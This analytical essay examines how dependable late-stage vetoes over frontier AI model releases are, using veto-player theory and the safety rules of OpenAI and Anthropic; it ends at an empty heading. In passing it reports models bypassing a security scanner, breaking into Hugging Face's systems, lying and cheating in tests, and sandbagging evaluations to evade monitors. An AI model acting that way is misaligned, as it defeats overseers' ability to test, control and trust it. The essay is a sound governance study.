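# How dependable are last-stage vetoes over the release of frontier AI models?

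## What a last-stage veto is and how to judge one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It is a large neural network that can write, program and reason, and that increasingly carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. The term also has a legal meaning, which depends partly on how much computing went into training the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the maker of ChatGPT meets its legal duties, uses the definitions in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Such rules address the risk of rare but very large harm. Under the framework, severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

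A frontier AI model passes through a series of gates between training and launch. A gate is a point at which a release needs someone's approval, or at which someone's objection can stop it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, proposed that developers assess risks before deployment, open their models to outside scrutiny and use the findings to decide whether to release. The largest developers now do much of this. A last-stage veto is the power to stop a release at one of the late gates, when the company has already scheduled, announced or prepared the launch. Whether such a veto should reassure anyone depends on how often people use it and whether they use it against the right models.

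### From training to launch

The path to release varies between companies and its steps overlap, but training comes first. Engineers train the network on an enormous body of text and other data, then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. The executives and research leads who control the computing budget can stop a run. By then the company has spent heavily on chips and electricity, but it has usually promised little to anyone outside. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety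 documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would create a checkpoint partway through training. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Tests of capability and safety, run during and after training, measure what a model can do in dangerous fields, such as hacking or the design of biological weapons, and how well its safeguards hold. A company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards must be in place before release, may also set the timing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these frameworks by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that they typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Testers mostly report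 their results and leave the decision to others, though a company can make a test binding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released on 3 September 2026, describes a "blocking" evaluation of alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that comes before any internal use. By this point the company has already incurred most of the cost of training, and product teams may be planning around the model.

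Next, employees start to use the model in their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reported that models at this stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and that each move to a new stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The people who run the internal rollout can halt it. OpenAI has described pausing the internal deployment of one new model after incidents that included the model bypassing a security scanner. By this stage, employees are used to relying on the model, and their experience with it influences the decision to launch.

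The next step is the review that most people mean by a final sign-off. At OpenAI, a staff panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads two documents, one on whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and one on the strength of the safeguards. The panel assesses the remaining risk and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "makes recommendations to OpenAI Leadership on whether it's safe enough to deploy." Leadership makes the decision, but above it there may be a board committee that oversees the process and, in some companies, can halt a release. The formal powers of these bodies vary considerably between companies.

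Commitments accumulate during these weeks. The marketing department has a date, large customers have seen previews and made plans, engineers have reserved the computing capacity that will serve the public, and a competitor may be about to launch something similar. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as striving to regain the initiative with a model that OpenAI said surpassed Anthropic's best. Safety rules also address competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

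A government may also step in, often late, because officials work to their own timetable. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

Companies now tend to launch models in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Each stage gives the company another chance to stop, but it also adds customers who have built on the model and will complain if it is withdrawn.

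A manager who cancels a training run saves the money it would have cost, while a committee that refuses a finished model saves none of that money and also breaks promises. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run to keep the burden of that work small. But an early gatekeeper knows much less, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Even a finished round of tests may understate what a model can do, because users later find better tools and techniques for drawing out its abilities, so OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. A late gatekeeper has the best evidence anyone will have before launch, but refusing the model is most expensive at that point.

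### When a release counts as settled

As a working test, a release is settled once it has a date or an announcement, either in public or inside the company. Any gate that can still stop it after that is a late-stage veto point. This test excludes shelved prototypes because developers abandon experiments all the time, and counting each one as a veto would make late-stage vetoes look misleadingly common.

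Internal release dates have to count, or the record would leave out the least public cancellations. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had planned to launch that model in October 2026 and dropped the plan over safety concerns from internal testing. That plan passes the test because it specified a month. But outsiders learn of an internal date only when the company discloses it or someone leaks it, so any list of reversals will be incomplete.

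Some cases are hard to classify. Axios also reported that OpenAI had slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing, after judging that the model's hacking ability might reach the top level on the company's scale. That counts as a reversal only if the company had already fixed a release date; otherwise it was ordinary caution. A company that sets no date until its reviewers have finished will never have a reversal to report, even though its reviewers may be the most powerful in the industry. The test deliberately excludes such companies because it is meant to show what happens when someone objects to a launch that is already under way.

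A reversal is any change to a settled release decision, and it takes one of four forms. Suppose a company has told its customers to expect a new model on 1 March.

- Cancellation: on 20 February the company drops the model and tells customers to wait for its successor.
- Delay: the company moves the launch to 1 May so that engineers can repair a safeguard.
- Narrowing: the model comes out on 1 March, but only for 40 hospitals, and without the feature that lets it run programs.
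- Withdrawal after launch: the model comes out on 1 March for everyone, and the company switches it off on 9 March.

These differ greatly in how much the company gives up and how much protection they give. A delay may change only the model's release date, or it may give engineers the time they need to fix a serious fault. Narrowing the release can solve the whole problem if the danger lay in who would have access. It counts as a reversal only if the company had settled on a wider release, so a launch the company had always planned to carry out in stages does not qualify. Withdrawal is impossible once anyone can download a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), so the check before launch is the last chance to stop such a model. When OpenAI postponed a model of this kind, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as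 quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

### What happens if the gatekeeper does nothing

The default outcome, meaning what happens if the committee does not act, deserves as much attention as the committee's formal power to refuse. Two committees with the same members and the same doubts can produce opposite results if their defaults differ. If a release needs the committee's approval, a reviewer who is ill, overloaded or undecided holds up the launch, and the team that wants to ship has to bring the evidence. If the release goes ahead unless the committee objects, the reviewer has to find the fault, make the case before the deadline and take the blame for the missed date. A body that only gives advice can neither approve nor block a release, however late in the process it gives that advice.

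Published rules tend to make non-release the default once reviewers find too much risk. Under OpenAI's governance framework, a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels is not released unless further safeguards reduce that risk. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly asks developers to set risk thresholds and matching safeguards in advance, and to be ready to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing. This default takes effect only after someone concludes that the risk is too high, which leaves open what happens when reviewers cannot tell. OpenAI says in its framework that it has at times treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out. The finding about the model is then cautious by default, but someone must still choose the safeguards and decide whether to release it.

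The default in practice may also differ from the written one. Once a company has announced a release date, colleagues are likely to take approval for granted, and a reviewer who merely withholds a signature will seem to be blocking the launch. A rule that requires approval before release can then work like one that allows release unless someone objects.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two proportions describe how dependable a gate is. The catch rate is the share of unacceptable releases that the gate stops. If ten such releases reach a committee and it stops eight, its catch rate is 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable releases that the gate stops. Both are needed to judge a gate, because a committee could catch every unacceptable release by blocking everything, which would make it useless, or avoid false alarms by approving everything.

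Both rates require a standard, separate from the committee's verdict, for which releases should be stopped. A natural standard is that a release is unacceptable if its risk, with the planned safeguards in place, exceeds the limit set by the company or by law. Delaying or narrowing a release then counts as a catch if it brings the risk below that limit.

Applying the standard is harder. The public never uses a model that a company holds back, so outsiders can seldom tell a correct veto from a false alarm. After OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli said that the company was right to withhold a model that had not met its safety threshold. But he added, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Decisions to release a model are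 also hard to judge, because harm may come late or in a form that nobody traces back to the model, and a risky release may turn out well by luck.

A catch also requires that the gatekeeper notice the danger and be willing to act on it, and either can fail separately. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told the Science Media Centre that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The model was acting under instruction, so this does not show that it hides its abilities unprompted, but it does give a reviewer who relies on test scores reason for concern. Six days after the launch, the company added a caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published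 account of the model's test results, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Better tests would not help if a committee saw the danger and approved the release anyway. Barez wanted independent oversight because he did not think that such choices should depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

Outsiders can rarely observe either rate directly. They can sometimes see how often a gate refuses, but that is a poor substitute, because an effective gate and a useless one can both have no refusals. A committee that has approved all twenty releases it reviewed might approve whatever arrives, in which case the gate is useless. Or everyone in the company might know that the committee will turn down a model with weak safeguards, so teams repair such models or drop them before review. A change that people make because they expect an objection is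 called an anticipated reaction, and it leaves no veto in the record. It is also possible that all twenty models were fine, or that earlier gates had already removed the bad ones.

Separating these explanations requires looking at what happened before the meeting. If dated drafts show that engineers added a safeguard a week before review, and messages show that they did so because they expected a refusal, then the veto had an effect without being used. Something similar may have happened before the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI slowed the release for more testing, and two days before launch its *Path to Astra* stated that the model's hacking ability required stronger safeguards. OpenAI then released the model with added protections. Only the company's internal records could show whether staff built those protections because they expected reviewers to object, because the written rule required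 them, or because the model itself alarmed them.

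## What veto-player theory predicts about a final sign-off

Political scientists use veto-player theory to explain when people who can refuse a decision but cannot make one, such as presidents who veto bills or voters in a referendum, change the outcome. They developed it for legislatures, but a release decision has the same basic parts: someone proposes, someone else can refuse, and a default outcome follows if they don't agree.

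### Position in the chain

Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, used the history of national health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland to test doctors' reputation for being able to block any health reform they disliked. Doctors in private practice objected in all three countries. Swedish doctors seemed to be in a strong position, since nearly all of them belonged to a single association and they were the scarcest, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in the late 1950s against 710 in Switzerland. Yet Sweden's government eventually put every hospital doctor on a salary, while Swiss doctors won the right to charge richer patients more.

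Immergut argued that a veto belongs to a point in the chain of decisions, and that a group has power only if it can reach such a point. In Sweden the Social Democrats held majorities in both chambers, so the upper house, designed as a brake, confirmed what ministers had agreed. In France the doctors' allies in parliament held off fee controls for years. Then the constitution of 1958 allowed the government to legislate by decree, and within two years it had imposed the controls. Majorities in both chambers backed rival bills, without effect. In Switzerland, opponents of a law could force a referendum on it. Voters rejected a tuberculosis law that had passed one chamber unanimously and the other three votes short of unanimity. Officials withdrew their next plan, which included limits on doctors' fees, because interest groups were too divided over it. In 1961 they announced a smaller reform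 without compulsory insurance or fee limits, hoping to avoid another referendum.

A company's safety team is in much the same position as those doctors. Its expertise matters less than whether a launch needs its consent and whether anyone later in the process can reverse its decision.

Counting the points where someone could object is not enough to predict whether a decision will be blocked. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) argues that the effect of these points depends on how stable a country's party system is. It compares Slovakia, whose government pushed through radical health reforms in 2002–2004 although opponents had more chances to block them, with Hungary, where an attempt in 2006–2008 collapsed although opponents had very few. Outcomes at two AI companies with identical committees might differ just as widely.

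*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) states the argument geometrically. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Each veto player has an ideal outcome and prefers outcomes closer to it. The winset of the status quo is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is small, only small changes can pass, and if it is empty, nothing can. When outcomes lie on a single line, the winset is empty whenever the status quo is between the two most extreme ideals, because any move would take at least one veto player further from their ideal. That stretch of the line is the unanimity core, which Tsebelis calls the Pareto set.

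Tsebelis (2002) concedes in a footnote to *Veto Players* that "winset of the default outcome" would be more accurate than "winset of the status quo", because a failed vote does not always leave things as they were. The difference matters for AI releases because the status quo before launch is that the public does not have the model, but under some rules the model launches if reviewers disagree.

### An example in weeks of delay

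Suppose a company has finished a model and must decide how many weeks to hold it back for more safety work. The chief executive wants 0 weeks, the safety head wants 6 and a board committee wants 2. All three must agree. The chief executive makes one offer, and each of the other two accepts it if it is at least as close to the delay they want as the delay that would follow a refusal. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) uses this take-it-or-leave-it offer as its core model.

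If a refusal would delay the launch by 20 weeks, perhaps because the company would lose the computing capacity it had reserved, the safety head accepts an immediate launch. An immediate launch is 6 weeks from her ideal, while a 20-week delay is 14 weeks from it, so her veto gains her nothing. If a refusal would delay the launch by only 8 weeks, which is 2 weeks from her ideal, she turns down any delay shorter than 4 weeks, and the chief executive has to offer 4.

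In general, if a refusal means a delay of *q* weeks and *q* is more than 6, the chief executive offers a delay of 12 − *q* weeks or 0, whichever is larger. If *q* is between 0 and 6, it is in the unanimity core, so nobody can improve on it with the others' consent. The table gives the outcome for several values of *q*, both when the chief executive makes the offer and when the safety head makes it and the chief executive can only accept or refuse.

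| Delay if they do not agree (weeks) | Outcome if the chief executive makes the offer | Outcome if the safety head makes the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 |

When the chief executive makes the offer, the veto is worth most if a refusal would give the safety head exactly what she wants, and it is worth nothing in the cases at either end of the table.

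The board committee has not affected any of these results. If refusal delays the launch by 20 weeks, the committee would accept an immediate launch, and if refusal delays it by 8, the committee would accept a 4-week delay. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed. Its ideal lies between those of the other two players, so it welcomes any change that both of them want. The same would be true of five more committees with ideals anywhere between 0 and 6 weeks. A committee that wanted 7 weeks would hold out for 6 if refusal meant 8, but if refusal meant 20, even a committee that wanted 10 would accept an immediate launch. Adding gates therefore gives a company no more protection if the people staffing them have views within the existing range.

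A board that hears appeals can eliminate the delay that the safety head's veto would otherwise win. Suppose the committee has no veto of its own but can overrule the safety head, and a refusal that stands delays the launch by 8 weeks. The committee's ideal delay is 2 weeks, so it would overrule her, because launching at once is 2 weeks from its ideal and waiting 8 weeks is 6 weeks from it. The chief executive knows this and offers no delay, so she loses the 4 weeks she could have won. Cameron and McCarty treat votes in Congress to override a president's veto in the same way, because a president gains nothing by vetoing a bill that the legislature would pass anyway.

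The last column of the table shows the advantage of being the one who proposes the plan, a role political scientists call agenda setting. Tsebelis argues that this advantage shrinks as the winset does, and the example fits this. If a refusal would delay the launch by 3 weeks, it makes no difference who proposes. At 8 weeks, the choice of proposer changes the launch date by 2 weeks. At 20 weeks, the same three people with the same vetoes launch either immediately or after 6 weeks, depending on who proposes. So the party that writes the release plan gains most when everyone badly wants to avoid a breakdown.

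### What makes a veto weak

When refusal would delay the launch by 20 weeks, the safety head's veto fails because using it would hurt her too. The chief executive would lose even more, but that gives her no leverage because he knows she will not refuse. He therefore has a reason to make refusal more disruptive. If he brings the model to review so late that refusal would delay the launch by 20 weeks instead of 8, he saves 4 weeks and the 20-week delay never happens. Announcing a date or promising the model to customers has the same effect, even if he does not intend it. She could protect herself with a rule requiring her to refuse any launch before 6 more weeks of work, because he could then no longer count on her giving way.

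Time pressure sometimes helps the gatekeeper instead. Tsebelis mentions that upper chambers with no veto, such as the British House of Lords, have killed bills by delaying them until an election. A reviewer who can delay a launch by only two weeks may have considerable bargaining power if a competitor is due to launch in one week.

A chief executive who can replace the safety head has an easier method. If refusal means 8 weeks, replacing a safety head who wants 6 weeks with one who wants 4 reduces the concession from 4 weeks to zero. Tsebelis describes a similar effect in parliamentary systems, where parliament chooses the government from its own majority. Because the two want the same things, requiring both to approve a law adds no check. Board approval could likewise add no check on a chief executive to whom the members owe their seats.

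The veto also fails in the top row of the table, where disagreement leads to an immediate launch. Strictly speaking, the safety head has no veto there, because the launch does not need her agreement. The chief executive is the veto player, because any delay needs his. A gate that lets a release through unless someone objects is a milder case. An objection still stops the launch, so the gate weakens only a reviewer who is unsure, short of time or afraid to speak up.

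American budgets provide some evidence that the result of disagreement matters this much. Kiewiet and McCubbins, whose work Cameron and McCarty review, studied what happens to spending when Congress and the president fail to agree on a bill. They argued that the veto should give a president strong power to cut spending but much less power to increase it, and their analysis of appropriations supported this.

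### Why a strong veto may leave no record

In Cameron and McCarty's basic model, nobody ever uses a veto. The proposer knows what the other side will accept and offers no less, so we can't judge a veto holder's power by counting vetoes. In the example, the minutes record unanimous approval whether refusal would have meant 8 weeks or 20, even though the veto produced a month of extra safety work in one case and none in the other.

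The political scientist Carl Friedrich had described the mechanism decades earlier and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. In one of his examples, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react, and so avoided having to reverse course. To detect this hidden influence, he proposed looking for reversals. If an observer can trace even one or two to a particular person or group, that person or group has probably shaped many other decisions too. By this rule, one well-documented case of a safety team stopping a launch is evidence that the team also influenced launches it did not stop.

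Vetoes do occur in practice, and Cameron and McCarty attribute them to proposers misjudging the people they face. Suppose that a refusal delays release by 8 weeks, and the chief executive does not know whether the safety head wants a delay of 6 weeks or only 3. She would accept an offer of 4 in either case, but would accept 0 only if she wants 3. If he thinks the chance that she wants 6 is less than one half, his expected delay from offering 0 is under 4 weeks, so he takes the gamble. If she does want 6, she vetoes the release. The veto shows that he misjudged her, but it may be weak evidence of how strong her position is. Cameron and McCarty also derive formally that vetoes should be more common when the two sides want very different things.

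A gatekeeper may also refuse a plan she could accept, to build a reputation that brings her a better offer next time. This motive weakens when few decisions remain. Cameron and McCarty report that data on American presidents supported a related prediction, that vetoes of important bills become rarer towards the end of a legislative session. A safety head has this reason to refuse a model if she expects to review a dozen more, but not if she is about to leave. Threats can also improve an offer without any refusal. In models of veto bargaining, a president who objects early wins larger concessions, even though he is sometimes bluffing.

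A proposer sometimes wants its proposal to be vetoed. Groseclose and McCarty modelled a legislature that sends the president a bill he is bound to reject, to make him look extreme to voters, and they found that presidents' approval ratings fell after vetoes. Similarly, a chief executive whose engineers are already running late might want the safety team to veto a release so that the team takes the blame for the delay.

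### How well the theory fits a company

The pure theory makes the strong assumptions that everyone has complete information and cares only about policy (Ganghof and Schulze, *Institutionen und Vetospieler*). Ganghof (2003) also argues in a critical review that researchers have trouble identifying the veto players, wrongly treat different kinds as equivalent and struggle to establish what each of them wants. All three problems are worse in a company, where outsiders may not even know who attended the sign-off meeting.

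Cameron and McCarty found repeated support for the formal models of vetoes in the few studies that tested them carefully, mostly on American presidents. But two of the models did poorly in one paper's tests on veto overrides, to which Cameron (2012) responds in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*. The closest laboratory evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often reject low offers, even though they would profit from accepting. A safety head who feels that a chief executive has left her little choice may do the same, though Cameron and McCarty caution that the ultimatum game differs from veto bargaining in important ways.

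The example also assumes that she minds a week too many as much as a week too few. Someone worried about a catastrophe would mind a week too few more. If she thinks each missing week is three times as bad as each surplus one, she no longer accepts an immediate launch when refusing means a 20-week delay, and the chief executive has to offer her a delay of about 9 days. A gatekeeper who cares enough about the danger can therefore get some delay even when a veto would hold up the launch for much longer than she wants.

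A larger difference is that a president usually knows whether he likes a bill, while a safety head may not know whether a model is dangerous. Suppose she wants no delay if the model is sound and a 12-week delay if it has a hidden fault, and her refusal delays the launch by 8 weeks. If she thinks a week too few is as bad as a week too many, she accepts an immediate launch when she puts the chance of a fault below one half, and insists on the full 8 weeks when she puts it above. If she thinks a week too few is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to one in ten. In both cases, a small shift in her estimate across the threshold changes the delay from 0 weeks to 8.

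In Cameron and McCarty's models, the proposer does not know what the gatekeeper will accept. In a release review, the gatekeeper (the safety head) also lacks information about the product. This makes evidence about the product more valuable than the formal power to refuse, and the chief executive's staff usually produce that evidence. A chief executive who decides which tests to run and when the safety head sees the results can often get his launch date without bargaining over it. But refusing gives her time to learn more, a benefit the standard model leaves out. She gains far more from the delay if she can order her own tests than if she has to wait for the product team to report back.

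Another assumption of the models is that a veto holds once someone has used it. This is not always true, even in politics. Tsebelis recounts that when the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a hostile right-wing majority, the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A company can often rewrite the rule that created the veto, or release the AI model despite it.

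The option to bypass a veto weakens it even if nobody uses that option. In the earlier case, refusal means 8 weeks of delay and the chief executive has to offer the veto holder 4. If he could ignore a refusal and launch anyway, and he reckons the resignations and bad publicity would be as bad for him as 3 weeks of delay, he would rather bypass her than wait 8 weeks. She knows that refusing would then still lead to an immediate launch, so she has nothing to lose by approving one. He offers 0 weeks and she signs. To restore her 4 weeks, someone outside the bargain, such as a regulator or a court, would have to make bypassing her worse for him than 8 weeks of delay.

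## What company rules let reviewers and boards do

Most pre-launch checks exist because a company wrote them into its own rules, which determine whether a reviewer who objects can block a release or only advise against it. Six facts matter for each company: who recommends, who decides, who can overrule the decision, what happens if nobody acts, whether the company must publish a refusal, and who can change the rule. OpenAI's rules are the hardest to piece together because it wrote several overlapping documents at different times for different audiences.

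### OpenAI's staff reviewers

The main text is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level in any of these areas if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Models that open a route to harm with no ready precedent reach the Critical level and need safeguards even during development.

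Severe harm here means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal framework sets a much lower threshold. A reviewer might therefore have grounds to object under one document but not the other.

Before a launch, the Safety Advisory Group approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It can also ask for deeper tests, including tests by outside laboratories. The framework covers only launches and updates that could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not address, and the group makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case qualifies. That decision may matter more than any later review, because if the group rules that an update is outside the framework, the update needs no further review under it.

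The group can only advise on the launch itself, and leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI adds that the group will strive to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which gives it little encouragement to oppose a launch outright. The group is therefore not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. If its members think the safeguards are too weak, the executives can still decide that they are good enough and launch without breaking the rule.

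If the group can't reach a conclusion about a High-level model, the launch should wait, because nobody has yet found the safeguards sufficient. This default is cautious but fragile, because the executives waiting for the group's advice also make the final decision.

OpenAI's rules do not require it to disclose a refusal to the public. The company commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. When OpenAI launches a major model, it must publish an account of the tests and its reasons for deployment. That requirement does not cover a model that never launches.

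One clause also lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. A competitor's release could still remove the basis for a reviewer's objection, even if the model under review hasn't changed.

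### The board committee's power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the company's executives. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions. In September 2024, the company made the committee an independent body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The wording does not make clear whether the committee could act without the rest of the board.

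A year later, the committee gained a firmer basis for its authority. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed each concession. The committee became a committee of the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security across the corporation. It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release, and has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. When the corporation's own directors decide such matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and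 ignore stockholders' financial interests.

If the committee fails to meet before launch day, a right of approval blocks the model's release, while a power to halt allows it to go ahead. The public summary of the undertakings includes both powers, but the contract that would settle which one applies to an ordinary launch is not public. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. Under a narrow definition, the committee's strong power would cover very few decisions.

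The committee could also have a strong power but not want to use it. When the coalition wrote in September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. This overlap is close to what Tsebelis calls absorption. The duty to consider only the mission when making safety decisions is meant to counter it, but outsiders cannot check whether directors are able to set the company's finances aside.

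The undertakings gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, a founder of the field of AI alignment who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. His appointment appears to meet the requirement because he is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. He also joined the committee and kept his post as a technical adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models. The Foundation said that in his adviser role he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

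Staffing may limit the committee more than its mandate does. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The corporation must, however, supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. Without its own staff, the committee would have to rely on evidence from the company it is checking.

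No published rule lets an executive overrule the committee. But the Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in an unpublished written resolution, which the board could presumably amend. The undertakings require the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control or a reduction in its right to appoint directors. The coalition's list of those changes does not include amending the committee's contract.

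### A framework under revision

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI gave the background in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During a test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in hacking.

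The old text required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The text did not specify them itself, because OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused some training in August, resumed its largest run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical under the existing framework. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have drawn them from a standard written in advance. OpenAI could answer that the rule requires it to specify safeguards but does not say where. The wording allows both readings, and OpenAI was left to choose between them even though it wanted to release the model.

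OpenAI had said it would review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but the replacement for the April 2025 version had not appeared when the coalition published its review in September, 17 months later. The April 2025 version is therefore still the best guide to who decides, although it predates the restructuring. It describes the committee as providing "oversight" but omits the committee's power to halt a release, which is the strongest veto in the company.

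In the autumn, OpenAI added or proposed checks earlier in the process. Its September proposal for safety cases was not yet a settled rule. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The between-stage safety reviews it described in November are firmer. If the evidence falls short of the standard, the company may stop training or hold back the release, according to 日本時事新聞. The same report says that the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, while the board committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the group reviews every model or only some.

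OpenAI's procedure for changing its rules also gives the committee less power than it once had on paper. In 2024 OpenAI planned a single safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the legal framework of May 2026, the Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers or the executives can propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" and publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days of the update. The committee might still object, and its contractual right might cover these changes, but the procedure does not give it a vote.

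### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote up a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share that decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of its directors but had no vote on individual models.

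If the chief executive and the officer both had to agree, which is the natural reading, the officer had a veto that OpenAI's staff reviewers lack. How much that veto added is less clear. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can stand up to a chief executive more easily than a junior employee can, but may also be more likely to share the chief executive's view of when a model should ship.

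From 2023 the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company would stop scaling them up or delay their deployment until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this as a unilateral promise. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter measures moved into the second category. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade itself against those goals. Time magazine reported that, under the new text, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

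Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and their models are at least as dangerous. A pause then removes only one of several sources of risk, and the company loses influence by pausing. The argument is weaker when the danger is specific to one model, such as a model that evades its own monitoring, because a competitor's launch does not make that model safer. It also does not account for how the promise strengthened anyone inside the company who wanted a delay, much as a rule requiring refusal helped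 the safety head in the bargaining example. An officer at Anthropic who wants a delay now has to persuade colleagues on the merits, and they can reply that the policy does not require one.

The change still has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives false assurance, and outsiders are better off knowing that before the pressure arrives. But the old promise was most valuable as a commitment that would hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition was making it harder to keep.

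### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

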